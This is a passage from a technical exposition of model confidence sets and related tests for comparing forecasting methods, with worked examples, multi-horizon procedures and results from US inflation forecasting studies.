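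Independence makes the problem much worse, as Aparicio and López de Prado acknowledge in a note. If the returns had a correlation of 0.9, the 116 years would fall to 12. Macroeconomic forecasts are usually closer to the correlated case, because all the methods miss the same surprises. With four methods, normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.9 between losses and 240 months of one-month forecasts, a method's MSFE has to be about 9% higher than the best method's for an even chance of removing it in a comparison between the two. That is a demanding threshold, but published gains are often this large. At twelve months, the overlap can leave the equivalent of only 30 independent months, and the gap then has to be about 27%.

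The criticism about multiple testing is harder to accept, because adding candidates does not make the procedure more likely to drop the best methods, as Barde's results for 2,000 candidates confirm. It does apply if a researcher tries hundreds of models and enters only the ten most successful.

Hansen and colleagues defend large sets as an honest report of weak data. That is a good reply to anyone who wants a single winner from every comparison, because a method that always picks one uses no more information. It less fully answers someone who hoped for a short list, since Kim and Ramdas's procedure, which has a weaker guarantee, removed inferior methods far more often in the same simulations.

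### How the other candidates affect the result

In the three-method example, B drops out only because A is in the comparison. If the researcher had left A out, the t-statistic for B against C would have been 1.0 and both would have stayed in the set. B's forecasts are the same either way. B's missing asterisk is therefore not evidence that C is better than B.

A method's MCS p-value can depend on which other methods are in the comparison. Hansen and colleagues' supplement compares the same Phillips curve forecasts of consumer price inflation for 1984–1996 with two sets of rivals. The forecasts' MCS p-value is 0.736 among 19 candidates and 0.022 among 24. Both comparisons cover the same months, and last year's inflation rate is the best forecast in both. But the second includes many averages of other forecasts, and 16 of the Phillips curve's 23 rivals there had a lower RMSFE, compared with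 5 of 18 in the first. The program removed methods according to how they compared with the group average, so the Phillips curve looked worse in the stronger group.

The faulty test statistic may have exaggerated the change. The range statistic should also be less sensitive to this problem, because the Phillips curve's t-statistic against last year's rate would be the same in both comparisons. The range statistic's critical value would still depend on the other candidates.

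Adding a terrible method does little harm when the procedure uses the range statistic. The procedure removes the method in an early round with a p-value near zero, and the remaining tests are the same as if it had never been included. Leaving out a strong and well-known competitor does more harm, because it can make it much easier for a new method to get an asterisk.

Whether a method is in the set also depends on the loss function. Hansen's *Current Research Projects*, a web page with abstracts of his papers, describes a 2003 comparison of 55 models of financial volatility. The set contained about a third of the models with squared errors, but only one with absolute errors, which give less weight to large misses. A method's place in a set based on MSFEs therefore doesn't show how well it would serve a user who is less concerned about large errors.

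### Beating a benchmark

Researchers often want to show that a new method beats a standard benchmark. An asterisk for the new method does not show this, even if the benchmark has none. Suppose B is the benchmark in the three-method example, so that the ratios are 0.95 for A, 1.00 for B and 1.14 for C. B is outside the set and C is inside it, although C's MSFE is 14% higher than B's. B is excluded because of its comparison with A, which is not evidence that C beats B. A method can also clearly beat the benchmark and still be outside the set, because a third method is better than both.

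Some tests address the question directly for a benchmark named in advance. One is the reality check, which the econometrician Halbert White published in 2000. It tests the hypothesis that no alternative has a lower expected loss than the benchmark. Its statistic is the largest improvement in average loss over the benchmark, and a bootstrap estimates how large this improvement could be by chance when many alternatives are tried.

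In 2005, Hansen proposed a more powerful version, the test of superior predictive ability. His abstract in *Current Research Projects* summarises the two changes. The test divides each improvement by its standard error and adjusts the bootstrap to the data so that clearly poor alternatives have less influence.

The first change matters when one alternative is erratic. Suppose alternative 1 improves on the benchmark by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, while alternative 2 is no better than the benchmark and has a standard error of 0.30. If their errors are independent, the reality check's 10% critical value is about 0.38, almost entirely because of alternative 2, so the improvement of 0.05 is not significant. After dividing by the standard errors, the critical value is about 1.6 and alternative 1's t-statistic is 2.5, so the test rejects.

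The second change deals with bad alternatives. The reality check computes its critical value as if every alternative were as good as the benchmark. Adding fifty very poor models therefore raises the critical value, even though none of them could plausibly have produced the best result. In a comparison of 330 volatility models, Hansen and Lunde found that the reality check lacked the power to distinguish good models from bad ones. Using the newer test, they found that GARCH(1,1), a simple standard model, was clearly inferior for IBM's share returns, but they found no evidence against it for an exchange rate.

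These tests can give a different result from the MCS for the same benchmark. If C is the benchmark in the three-method example, a one-sided test against A and B has a p-value of about 0.10. C's MCS p-value is 0.18, because the last comparison in the MCS procedure is two-sided. The one-sided test is designed for a researcher who only wants to know whether C can be beaten, and it gives slightly stronger evidence that it can.

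A rejection shows that at least one alternative is better than the benchmark, but not how the alternatives compare with each other. Hansen applied his test to many regression forecasts of annual US inflation, with a random walk as the benchmark. The random walk was inferior, and models with a Phillips curve structure performed best in the sample, but the test does not establish which regression is best. Romano and Wolf (2005) extended the approach to find all the alternatives that significantly beat the benchmark. Hansen and colleagues point out that this group depends on the benchmark and has no direct relation to the MCS.

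A test of superior predictive ability and the MCS also treat the benchmark differently when the data are weak. The test keeps the benchmark unless there is strong evidence that another method beats it, so a researcher may conclude that "nothing beats the autoregression" when the test had little chance of detecting a better method. The MCS applies the same standard to every candidate, keeping each one unless there is strong evidence against it. A paper about one established benchmark should therefore report a test against it, and a paper about choosing among methods should report the MCS. A paper that makes both claims has little reason not to report both, since they need only the saved losses.

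### "Superior" models

Bernardi and Catania call the surviving models the "superior set of models", which suggests that the procedure has shown them to be better than something. Catania still calls the output an SSM object, after this name, in the software manual. Baum and Otero more carefully describe the output of *MCSET*, their module for the statistical program Stata, as a set of models that the test cannot reject.

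An example in Catania's manual shows the problem with the label. It generates 500 observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and compares 11 constant forecasts from −0.5 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. The sixth forecast, 0, is the best by construction, with an expected squared error of 1.00, compared with 1.01 for its neighbours, −0.1 and 0.1.

With the range statistic at the 10% level, the set can never consist of the sixth forecast alone. If the sample mean is above zero, the sixth forecast may beat −0.1 significantly, but 0.1 then does better than usual. The reverse is true if the mean is below zero. In every sample, therefore, the "superior set" contains at least one forecast known to be inferior. "Methods not ruled out at the 10% level" is a clumsier but accurate description.

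### Ranking the survivors

Some papers rank the methods in the set by their MCS p-values or average losses. The average losses are still the best available guide to which method is more accurate, but the methods' survival suggests that their order may not hold in another evaluation period. In the three-method example, if C's true disadvantage against A is 0.20, as estimated, C would still come out ahead in about 9% of evaluation periods of the same length. If the true disadvantage is 0.05, C would come out ahead in 37%.

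MCS p-values are a worse basis for ranking methods. They reflect the order of removal, which depends on the noise in the loss differences as well as their size. C has a p-value of 0.18 and B has one of about 0.03, although B has the lower average loss. Many methods can also share a p-value, because each is a running maximum. In Hansen and colleagues' comparison, seven of the 19 forecasts share a p-value of 0.736, with RMSFEs from 1.318 to 1.393. Barde calls it meaningless to rank methods that are truly equal. But a set may also contain unequal methods, so a ranking of the methods in it can be right without being well supported.

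Since the work of Meese and Rogoff in 1983, economists have debated whether any economic model can consistently beat a random walk at forecasting exchange rates. Fan, Maneesoonthorn and Song (2025), in *A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle*, let the coefficients of such models change over time or switch off completely. They report that the resulting forecasts of the whole range of outcomes are better than the random walk's on many measures. An MCS ranking would not settle the debate. If one of these models ranked first in an MCS and the random walk ranked fifth, both would still be in the set, and the claim that the model beats the random walk would need a test between the two.

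### Averaging the survivors

Another use of the set is to decide which forecasts to average, an approach that Samuels and Sekkel (2017), in *Model Confidence Sets and forecast combination*, examined. An average is often more accurate than its parts because their errors partly cancel. For two unbiased forecasts with MSFEs of v₁ and v₂ and an error correlation of r,

MSFE of the average = (v₁ + v₂ + 2r√(v₁v₂)) ÷ 4

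In the three-method example, the losses of A and C have a correlation of 0.5, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.71 if the errors are normally distributed. The average of the A and C forecasts then has an MSFE of 0.94, lower than A's 1.00, even though C's is 1.20. The errors of A and B are almost identical, so the average of their forecasts has an MSFE of 1.02, which is worse than A alone.

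The 90% set, which contains A and C, is therefore a good choice for averaging here. Forecasts that differ from the others have noisy loss differentials, which make them harder to exclude from the set, and they are also the most likely to improve an average. But removing B makes almost no difference, because the average of all three methods has the same MSFE as the average of A and C, 0.94. The 75% set contains only A, so using it would lose the whole gain from averaging.

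More data would not solve this problem. With four times as many months and the same average losses, C's t-statistic against A would be 2.7, and even the 90% set would contain only A. That would correctly identify the best single method, but the average of A and C would still be better than A. An inferior method can be valuable in an average, and the MCS procedure cannot take this into account unless the researcher enters the average as a candidate.

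Attolico (2025), in *Opening the Black Box*, used the MCS in this way to estimate Singapore's current GDP growth before official figures were available. The study started from about 70 variables and several machine learning methods, selected models with the MCS, and combined them with equal weights or weights based on past performance. The better individual methods typically reduced errors by 40% to 60% relative to standard benchmarks, and the combinations reduced them further.

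The results cover 26 quarters, from 2017 to mid-2023, including the pandemic, so a few extreme quarters could affect them strongly. Anyone using this approach has to rebuild the set at each forecast date from the errors known by then, as with any data-dependent choice. For a twelve-month forecast, the latest known error comes from a forecast made at least a year earlier.

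## Reading twelve horizons together

Most papers build a separate MCS for each horizon. Readers who look along a method's row and conclude, for example, that it works well up to six months ahead are relying on several sets at once, but the 90% guarantee applies to each set separately. The sets for distant horizons are also based on less information, so a method can gain asterisks along its row without forecasting any better.

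### How often all twelve sets are right

Suppose each of the twelve 90% confidence sets has exactly a 90% chance of containing all the best methods at its horizon. On average, 1.2 of the sets will then omit at least one best method. If the sets were independent, the probability that none omits a best method would be 0.9^12, or about 0.28.

The results at the twelve horizons are not independent, because a surprise in inflation affects the forecast errors for that month at every horizon. The next table shows how much this matters when two methods are equally good at all twelve horizons. The correlation in the table is between the t-statistics at any two horizons.

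| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that all twelve sets contain both methods | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

In real tables, the correlation varies between pairs of horizons and papers rarely report it, so the true probability is unknown. This probability is close to 1 if a single method is clearly best at each horizon, because each set then almost always contains that method. The problem is greatest when several methods are about equally good, which is common in macroeconomics.

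The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 10% equally among the twelve sets. Each set then has an α of 0.83%, or a confidence level of about 99.2%, and all twelve are right with a probability of at least 90%, however the horizons are correlated. This makes the sets larger. With two methods, the critical value rises from 1.64 to 2.64, so detecting the same gap takes about 2.6 times as many months. In the earlier one-month example, the no-change forecast has an MCS p-value of 0.01, just above 0.0083, so it would return to the set, although its MSFE is 34% higher than the random forest's.

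A reader can apply the correction to a published table that reports the MCS p-values. The researcher needs many resamples, however, because a p-value of 0.0083 corresponds to only about eight of 1,000 resamples.

Fosten and Gutknecht (2021), in *Horizon confidence sets*, advise against Bonferroni corrections when there are many horizons, because the corrections become too conservative. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, which constructs confidence bands that contain a method's whole row of true relative losses with a stated probability. One version uses the Bonferroni correction. The other, sup-t, takes its critical value from the largest t-statistic across the row and so allows for the correlation between horizons.

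In theory, the sup-t bands have exactly the right coverage and the Bonferroni bands are slightly too wide. But in simulations with strong correlation over time, the estimated standard errors were too small, so sup-t bands that covered many comparisons tended to miss the true values too often. The extra width of the Bonferroni bands partly made up for this. Overlapping twelve-month forecasts have the same problem, which is a good reason to prefer the cruder Bonferroni correction for them.

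Pohle and colleagues also show how much reading the horizons jointly can change a conclusion. They compared a vector autoregression with time-varying coefficients to one with constant coefficients, using forecasts of the joint distribution of US GDP growth, inflation and the federal funds rate. The time-varying model's average loss was 15% lower at the shortest horizon, and the gain shrank but stayed positive at every horizon. Allowing for correlation over time roughly doubled the width of the separate 90% intervals, and the joint bands were considerably wider still. Under the joint bands, the gain was significant only up to three quarters ahead.

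A forecaster who decided before seeing the results to look only at the twelve-month column can use the ordinary 90% set. Anyone who looks for a pattern across the row or makes a claim about several horizons needs the correction.

### Why distant horizons have larger sets

A 300-month evaluation period contains 300 one-month spans but only 25 non-overlapping twelve-month spans. Consecutive twelve-month spans share eleven months, so each new month adds little information about them.

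The next table shows how likely a method is to survive a comparison with the best method if its MSFE is 15% higher at every horizon. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors, a correlation of 0.9 between the two methods' losses, a critical value of 2.3 (as for four methods) and the random-walk pattern of overlap used earlier to choose block lengths.

| | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
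|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlapping spans | 300 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Equivalent independent months | 300 | 142 | 74 | 37 |
| Expected t-statistic | 4.1 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Chance of surviving | 4% | 30% | 60% | 80% |

This method would typically have an asterisk at twelve months but not at one month. Its relative accuracy is the same at every horizon, though a paper might report that it "becomes competitive at longer horizons".

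The same thing can happen when a method's disadvantage grows with the horizon, as it does for the autoregression in the opening table. Quaedvlieg (2018), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, simulated two methods whose gap in expected loss widened with the horizon while the losses became noisier. In one setting with 500 observations, a 5% test detected the gap in 22% of simulations at one period ahead, 50% at five, 46% at ten and 40% at twenty. Beyond five periods, the inferior method became harder to remove even though the gap was still growing.

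To claim that a method improves with the horizon, a researcher has to test whether the ratio of its mean squared forecast error to the best method's changes between two horizons. It is not enough that the method is outside the model confidence set at the shorter horizon and inside it at the longer one.

### Better everywhere or better on average

Joint methods replace the twelve separate tests with one procedure for the whole row. The next table illustrates them with an invented comparison of an autoregression and a factor model at four horizons. The difference is the autoregression's MSFE minus the factor model's, so a positive number means the factor model has the lower MSFE.

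| | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE, autoregression | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| MSFE, factor model | 0.91 | 1.73 | 2.50 | 3.16 |
| Relative MSFE | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Difference | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Standard error | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| t-statistic | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

The calculations here assume that the evaluation period is long enough for the normal distribution to apply and that the t-statistics at any two horizons have a correlation of 0.5. Separate 90% sets have a critical value of 1.64, so they exclude the autoregression at three, six and twelve months. With a Bonferroni correction for four horizons, the critical value is 2.24, and the sets exclude the autoregression only at six months.

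In the published version of the same paper, Quaedvlieg (2021) defined two ways in which a method can be better over a whole path of forecasts. Let μ(h) be the expected value of the difference at horizon h. The factor model has

uniform superiority if the smallest μ(h) is above zero

average superiority if w(1)·μ(1) + … + w(H)·μ(H) is above zero

Here H is the longest horizon, and the weights w(h) add up to 1. Uniform superiority means the factor model is better at every horizon. Under average superiority, a gain at one horizon can offset a loss at another. Both tests are one-sided, with the null hypothesis that the factor model does not have the property.

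The test for average superiority is a Diebold–Mariano test on the weighted average of the losses. With equal weights, the average loss difference in the example is 0.425 and its standard error is 0.17. The t-statistic is 2.5, above the 5% critical value of 1.64, so the factor model is better on average.

Almost half of that average difference comes from the twelve-month forecasts, because errors are larger at long horizons. Weights that are inversely proportional to the autoregression's MSFE make the four horizons' contributions more equal and reduce the t-statistic to 2.2. Researchers should choose the weights in advance, because the weights express how much the forecaster cares about each horizon. A positive result is also weak evidence about any one horizon. If the factor model's one-month MSFE were 0.09 higher than the autoregression's instead of lower, the t-statistic with equal weights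 would still be 2.2.

The test for uniform superiority uses the smallest t-statistic in the row, which is 0.9. Quaedvlieg compares it with a bootstrap critical value, calculated as if the two methods were equally good at every horizon. In that case the smallest of four t-statistics is usually negative, so even a small positive value is unusual. The 5% critical value in the example is about 0.7, so by this test the factor model is better at every horizon. With many horizons the critical value can be negative, so a method can pass the test despite having the higher MSFE at some horizon.

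To compare more than two methods, Quaedvlieg extends the MCS to whole paths. The multi-horizon MCS contains every method that no other candidate beats, either uniformly or on average. The procedure has the usual rounds:

1. Calculate the uniform or average test statistic for every pair of methods, in both directions, and subtract that pair's critical value.
2. Take the largest result. A second bootstrap inside the first shows how large it could be by chance.
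3. If it is too large, remove the losing method of that pair from all horizons at once and repeat. Otherwise stop.

Combining horizons can make inferior methods much easier to detect. In one of the 2018 simulations, with ten methods and 500 observations, an average of 4.0 of the nine inferior methods stayed in the set when the comparison used one horizon, and 1.1 when it used twenty. But in these simulations the same method was best at every horizon. If different methods are best at different horizons, the uniform version may remove almost nothing, and the average version may remove the best one-month method because its twelve-month forecasts are poor.

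Quaedvlieg applied both tests to the 170 US series that Marcellino and colleagues had used to compare iterated with direct forecasts. He replaced their expanding estimation windows with rolling windows of 120 months, which his theory requires. With autoregressions on four past months, separate tests of each horizon favoured iterated forecasts for almost half of the series 19 months ahead but only about 30% at 20 months. A difference this large between neighbouring horizons is unlikely to reflect a real change in accuracy. Over all horizons from 2 to 24 months, iterated forecasts had average superiority for 50% to 70% of the series, depending on how he chose the number of past months, and uniform superiority for about 20%.

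### The dispute over the uniform test

Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, show that the uniform test rejects far too often because its null hypothesis covers many situations. The claim "better at every horizon" is false if the methods are equal at every horizon, or if they are equal at just one and the factor model is better at all the others. Quaedvlieg's critical value is correct in the first case but too low in the second.

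Suppose the two methods are tied at one month and the factor model is clearly better at three, six and twelve. With enough data, the t-statistics at the three longer horizons are very large, so the smallest of the four is almost always the one at one month. That statistic has a standard normal distribution and exceeds the critical value of 0.7 in about 25% of samples, so a test with a nominal level of 5% gives a false positive about 25% of the time. With twelve horizons and the same correlation of 0.5, the critical value falls to about 0.2 and the error rate rises to about 43%.

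Monschang and colleagues propose using the ordinary normal critical value, 1.64 at the 5% level, for any number of horizons. The test needs no correction for multiple horizons because a method has to pass at all of them, so adding a horizon cannot make a lucky win more likely. In the example, 0.9 is below 1.64, so the test does not establish that the factor model is uniformly superior.

The problem appears in Quaedvlieg's own simulations. In one design, the method under test was worse at the first horizon and better at all others, so it was not uniformly superior. Yet the 5% test found uniform superiority in up to 20% of simulations. Quaedvlieg explains that the test sometimes treats a small disadvantage as random variation, but these were still false rejections by the test's own definition.

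Monschang and colleagues repeated the analysis for four of the 170 series using the new critical values, and the evidence for uniform superiority almost disappeared. It remained for the ratio of inventories to sales and the six-month Treasury bill rate only when the comparison stopped at two months. It disappeared completely for the yield on top-rated corporate bonds, where Quaedvlieg had found that direct forecasts were uniformly better.

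They draw too strong a conclusion about the fourth series, employment outside agriculture. The test statistic for iterated forecasts is negative, which they interpret as a sign that direct forecasts are superior. But the statistic is a minimum across horizons, so a negative value shows only that iterated forecasts did worse at one or more of them. In Quaedvlieg's results, iterated forecasts did slightly worse at two months and significantly better at thirteen consecutive horizons from ten months on.

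The wording of the criticism later became milder. In two versions of the working paper's abstract, Monschang and colleagues called the size distortions "massive" and "substantial". The abstract of their journal article, Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026), mentions neither Quaedvlieg nor size distortions. There they write that they derive the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis, which ensures that the test has the correct size. The new abstract describes the same correction and does not withdraw the earlier result.

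The criticism affects any claim of uniform superiority that relies on the bootstrap critical values, including the figure of about 20% of the series. The working paper re-examined only four series, so it does not show how much lower the correct figure is. The uniform version of the multi-horizon MCS uses the same critical values, so it probably also removes methods too easily.

This problem does not affect average superiority or separate sets for each horizon. The null hypothesis for average superiority concerns a single number, the weighted average, so there is no hidden case in which one horizon is tied and the others are not. Monschang and colleagues' only objection to average superiority is that the forecaster has to choose the weights.

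The corrected test requires a method to be significantly better at every horizon, including the distant ones, where the data are least informative. Failing to establish uniform superiority over twelve months is therefore weak evidence against a method.

### Removing a method from one horizon at a time

A forecaster who can use different methods at different horizons does not need a single best method. Fosten and Gutknecht's procedure produces a separate set for each horizon but controls the error rate across all of them. They call these horizon confidence sets.

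It would be wrong to put every combination of method and horizon into one ordinary MCS. The procedure would then compare one method's twelve-month forecast with another's one-month forecast and might remove every twelve-month forecast simply because the distant future is harder to predict. Fosten and Gutknecht compare methods only within a horizon:

1. Start with all the methods at every horizon. The null hypothesis is that the methods remaining at each horizon have the same expected loss.
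2. Calculate the t-statistic for every pair of methods at every horizon and take the largest absolute value.
3. Compare it with a bootstrap critical value for this maximum. The bootstrap uses the same resampled months at all horizons.
4. If the maximum is too large, remove the worse method from that horizon only and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the example, the largest t-statistic is 2.5, at six months. The 10% critical value for four horizons with a correlation of 0.5 is 2.16, so the procedure removes the autoregression at six months. Only the factor model is left there, so three comparisons remain and the critical value falls to 2.06. The t-statistic at twelve months is 2.1, just large enough to remove the autoregression at that horizon. For the last two horizons the critical value is 1.92. The t-statistic at three months is 1.8, so the procedure stops.

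The procedure therefore removes the autoregression at two horizons, six and twelve months, whereas the Bonferroni correction removes it at one and separate 90% sets remove it at three. In large samples, the probability that every horizon's set contains all the best methods for that horizon is at least 90%.

Fosten and Gutknecht tested the procedure on simulated losses for two methods, with α at 10%. These are the average rejection rates with 500 observations and a correlation between neighbouring horizons:

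| | Horizon confidence sets | Separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal methods, 2 horizons | 15% | 20% |
| Equal methods, 4 horizons | 10% | 20% |
| Slightly unequal methods, 4 horizons | 39% | 52% |

In the simulations, the joint procedure makes fewer false removals than separate sets but also detects fewer real differences. The exact figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not define the average rejection rate. If it is the share of simulations with at least one false removal, the rate for separate sets should be about 19% with two independent horizons and 34% with four. If it is the average rate per horizon, it should be about 10% in both cases. The reported rate for separate sets with uncorrelated horizons is about 22% in both cases. The joint procedure's rate with two horizons is 15%, which is also above the nominal 10%. The simulations therefore do not show that the joint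 procedure has the correct error rate for twelve horizons.

Their application is to nowcasts, estimates of the current quarter's GDP growth made before the official figure appears. They compared a factor model based on 25 US series with a simple autoregression over 103 quarters from 1994 to 2019. Eleven dates, ten days apart from day 10 of the quarter to day 110, serve as the horizons, and both methods produced estimates for GDP and five of its components at each date.

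With squared errors and 75% model confidence sets, both the autoregression and the factor model stayed in the set at every date for GDP, consumption and imports. For investment, the procedure removed the autoregression at every date after the first two months of the quarter. For government spending, it removed the factor model after two months, and for exports, it removed the factor model at a few early dates. A forecaster could therefore average the two investment nowcasts until day 60 and rely on the factor model afterwards.

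Separate sets removed many more methods, and their results for GDP are hard to believe. They excluded the autoregression on days 20 and 30 and the factor model on day 50, although the two methods' MSFEs were very close throughout. The joint procedure removed neither. This does not prove that the methods are equally good, but a forecaster would be unwise to switch between them on this evidence.

In this application, Fosten and Gutknecht used the differences in average loss without dividing them by their standard errors. As in the reality check, the critical value then depends largely on the noisiest losses, usually those at the longest horizon. In the four-horizon example, the first critical value would be a raw difference of about 0.66. The twelve-month difference of 0.84 exceeds it, and the procedure goes on to remove the autoregression at twelve, six and three months. But if the twelve-month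 difference were 0.60, the procedure would stop immediately and keep the autoregression at every horizon, despite the t-statistic of 2.5 at six months.

### What the four-horizon example shows

The next table lists the methods that remain in the example under each approach. AR is the autoregression and FM is the factor model. The one-sided tests use the 5% level, which has the same critical value as a two-sided test at 10%.

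| Approach | h = 1 | h = 3 | h = 6 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate 90% sets | AR, FM | FM | FM | FM |
| Bonferroni correction | AR, FM | AR, FM | FM | AR, FM |
| Horizon confidence sets | AR, FM | AR, FM | FM | FM |
| Average superiority, equal weights | FM | FM | FM | FM |
| Uniform superiority, bootstrap critical value | FM | FM | FM | FM |
| Uniform superiority, normal critical value | AR, FM | AR, FM | AR, FM | AR, FM |

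The uniform and average tests each give one decision for the whole path, so each test's row repeats the same entry at every horizon. The factor model therefore appears in the one-month column of the average row, but this does not show it is better one month ahead, where its t-statistic is only 0.9.

The right approach depends on how the forecaster will use the result. A central bank that must forecast the whole path with one model can use average superiority, with weights that reflect its priorities. If it can use a different model at each horizon, horizon confidence sets are more useful. A claim that a method is better at every horizon requires the uniform test with the normal critical value.

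Researchers should also decide which horizons to include before they see the results. Leaving out the one-month column would raise the smallest t-statistic in the example from 0.9 to 1.8, and the factor model would then pass the corrected uniform test.

### Counting how often a method survives

Papers with many variables and horizons often summarise their results by counting how many model confidence sets each method belongs to. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* (April 2026) compares eight factor models with a large vector autoregression on 20 quarterly US variables. It evaluates forecasts one and four quarters ahead, using both squared error and a loss based on the predictive likelihood, which scores the whole forecast distribution. This gives 80 sets at the 90% level.

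The totals range from 72 for the vector autoregression to 80 for one of the factor models. The paper ranks all nine models by these totals and describes the two leading ones as slightly more robust.

The totals do not support such a ranking. The nine models remain in the sets 687 times out of a possible 720, so the ranking depends on 33 removals. If all nine were equally good, tests at exactly the 10% level would still exclude at least one model from about 8 of the 80 sets by chance. In the paper, 20 sets exclude at least one model, so some of the differences are probably real. But only three removals separate first place from third. The sets are also not independent evidence, because they use the same quarters and many of the variables move together.

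A method can also get a higher count because its forecasts are noisy. In the three-method example from the previous section, a method with an MSFE 20% above the best stayed in the set, while one only 5% above the best was excluded. If this happened for all 20 variables, the first method would have a count of 20 and the second a count of zero. Long horizons and short evaluation periods raise every method's count, so counts from different papers are not comparable.

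For variables such as GDP and industrial production, the paper concludes that the models "perform equally well" because they remain in the model confidence set (MCS). Its other results show that this inference can be misleading. For industrial production one quarter ahead, the top-ranked factor model's total squared error is 61% higher than the vector autoregression's in normal times, 88% higher in the 2008–2009 financial crisis and 7% lower during the pandemic. Both models are in the set for the full period, with MCS p-values of 1.000. A few enormous pandemic errors can dominate the average loss and make its standard error very large. The test is then unlikely to separate the models, even if their accuracy usually differs.

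The individual removals are more informative than the totals. The vector autoregression stays in 72 of the 80 sets. Four of its eight removals are for the gap between the three-month Treasury rate and the federal funds rate, where it drops out at both horizons and with both loss functions. This is good evidence that at least one of the factor models forecasts this gap better.

Forecast errors at neighbouring horizons share most of their shocks, so a method that is in the model confidence set at ten of twelve horizons has less support than ten independent tests would give it. A list of the horizons at which the method drops out, with its mean squared forecast error relative to the best method's and a joint confidence band, would be much more informative than the count.

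## US inflation: how the table changes with the evaluation period

A relative MSFE is an average over particular months, so methods can rank differently in another period. US inflation is a good case for seeing how much the period matters because economists have forecast it with similar data for 1970–1996, for 1990–2015, and for the pandemic and the inflation surge that followed.

### The 1970s and the 1990s

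Hansen and colleagues split their evaluation period into 1970–1983 and January 1984 to September 1996. They first compare 19 forecasts of inflation over the next year: two no-change forecasts, an autoregression, and 16 regressions that each add one indicator, such as building permits or unemployment, to past inflation. In the second comparison, they keep the no-change forecasts, the autoregression and the Phillips curve regression, which uses unemployment, but replace the other 15 regressions with 20 forecasts from factor models and from averages of many regressions. The next table shows how many rolling-window forecasts are in each 90% set.

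| Comparison | 1970–1983 | 1984–1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices, 19 forecasts | 9 | 19 |
| Consumer prices, 24 forecasts | 9 | 14 |
| Spending deflator, 19 forecasts | 13 | 19 |
| Spending deflator, 24 forecasts | 13 | 17 |

These counts come from the program with the faulty test statistic. Hansen and colleagues recalculated the sets for a supplement to their 2014 correction, and anyone citing a set should use that version. The error did not affect the RMSFEs.

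In the first comparison, the procedure removed about half the consumer price forecasts in the volatile early period and none in the calm later one. Hansen and colleagues explain that smooth inflation contains little information about which forecast is best. Low volatility cannot be the whole reason, because halving every forecast error would reduce the loss differentials and their standard errors to a quarter and leave the t-statistics unchanged. The relative spread between methods was also similar in both periods, with the highest MSFE about twice the lowest, excluding the forecast that repeats last month's rate. If the sets are roughly right, the gaps between methods must have been less consistent from month to month after 1984.

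The results also depend on which forecasts are compared. With the stronger rivals of the second comparison, 10 of the 24 consumer price forecasts drop out of the 90% set in the calm period. The MCS p-value falls from 0.736 to 0.022 for the Phillips curve and from 0.122 to 0.000 for the forecast that uses last month's rate. The latter's MSFE is more than three times the lowest in either comparison, so its inclusion in the first comparison's 90% set is weak evidence of its accuracy.

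The change in ranking is more striking than the change in set size. Here are the RMSFEs and ranks of five of the 19 consumer price forecasts.

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | Rank | 1984–1996 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building permits | 2.114 | 1 | 1.582 | 16 |
| Manufacturing and trade, relative to trend | 2.202 | 3 | 1.704 | 18 |
| Last year's inflation rate | 2.798 | 15 | 1.207 | 1 |
| Autoregression | 2.802 | 16 | 1.330 | 3 |
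| Last month's inflation rate | 3.290 | 19 | 2.140 | 19 |

Across all 19 forecasts, the rank correlation between the two periods is −0.09, or −0.04 with the expanding-window results in Hansen and colleagues' supplement. A forecast's rank in the first period therefore did not help predict its rank in the second, except for the forecast that came last in both. A forecaster who chose the building permits regression in 1984 because of its record would have had an MSFE 72% higher than one who repeated last year's inflation rate.

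Averages of many regressions performed more consistently across the two periods. In the second comparison, they account for four of the five forecasts that are in the 75% set for consumer prices in both periods. The simple average of the regressions on indicators of real activity had an MSFE 18% above the lowest in the first period and less than 10% above the lowest in the second.

### Random forests from 1990 to 2015

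Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2019), in *Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment*, asked whether machine learning could do better with far more data. They used 508 potential predictors, consisting of four lags each of inflation, 122 monthly US series and four common factors. They forecast 15 targets: consumer price inflation in each of the next twelve months, and total inflation over the next three, six and twelve months. The evaluation period covers the 312 months from January 1990 to December 2015.

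The random forest was the most accurate of the 21 methods overall. Each tree groups past months by their predictor values and forecasts the average inflation that followed the months in the group matching the current month. The forest averages the forecasts of 500 trees, each grown on a different resample of the data.

The next table gives RMSFEs relative to a random walk, which here uses last month's rate as the forecast. The "drifting-mean model" is an unobserved-components model with stochastic volatility. It estimates an underlying inflation rate that changes over time and allows the size of the shocks to change too.

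| Horizon | Autoregression | Drifting-mean model | Ridge regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| h = 2 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| h = 3 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| h = 4 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| h = 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| h = 6 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| h = 7 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| h = 8 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
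| h = 9 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| h = 10 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| h = 11 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| h = 12 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

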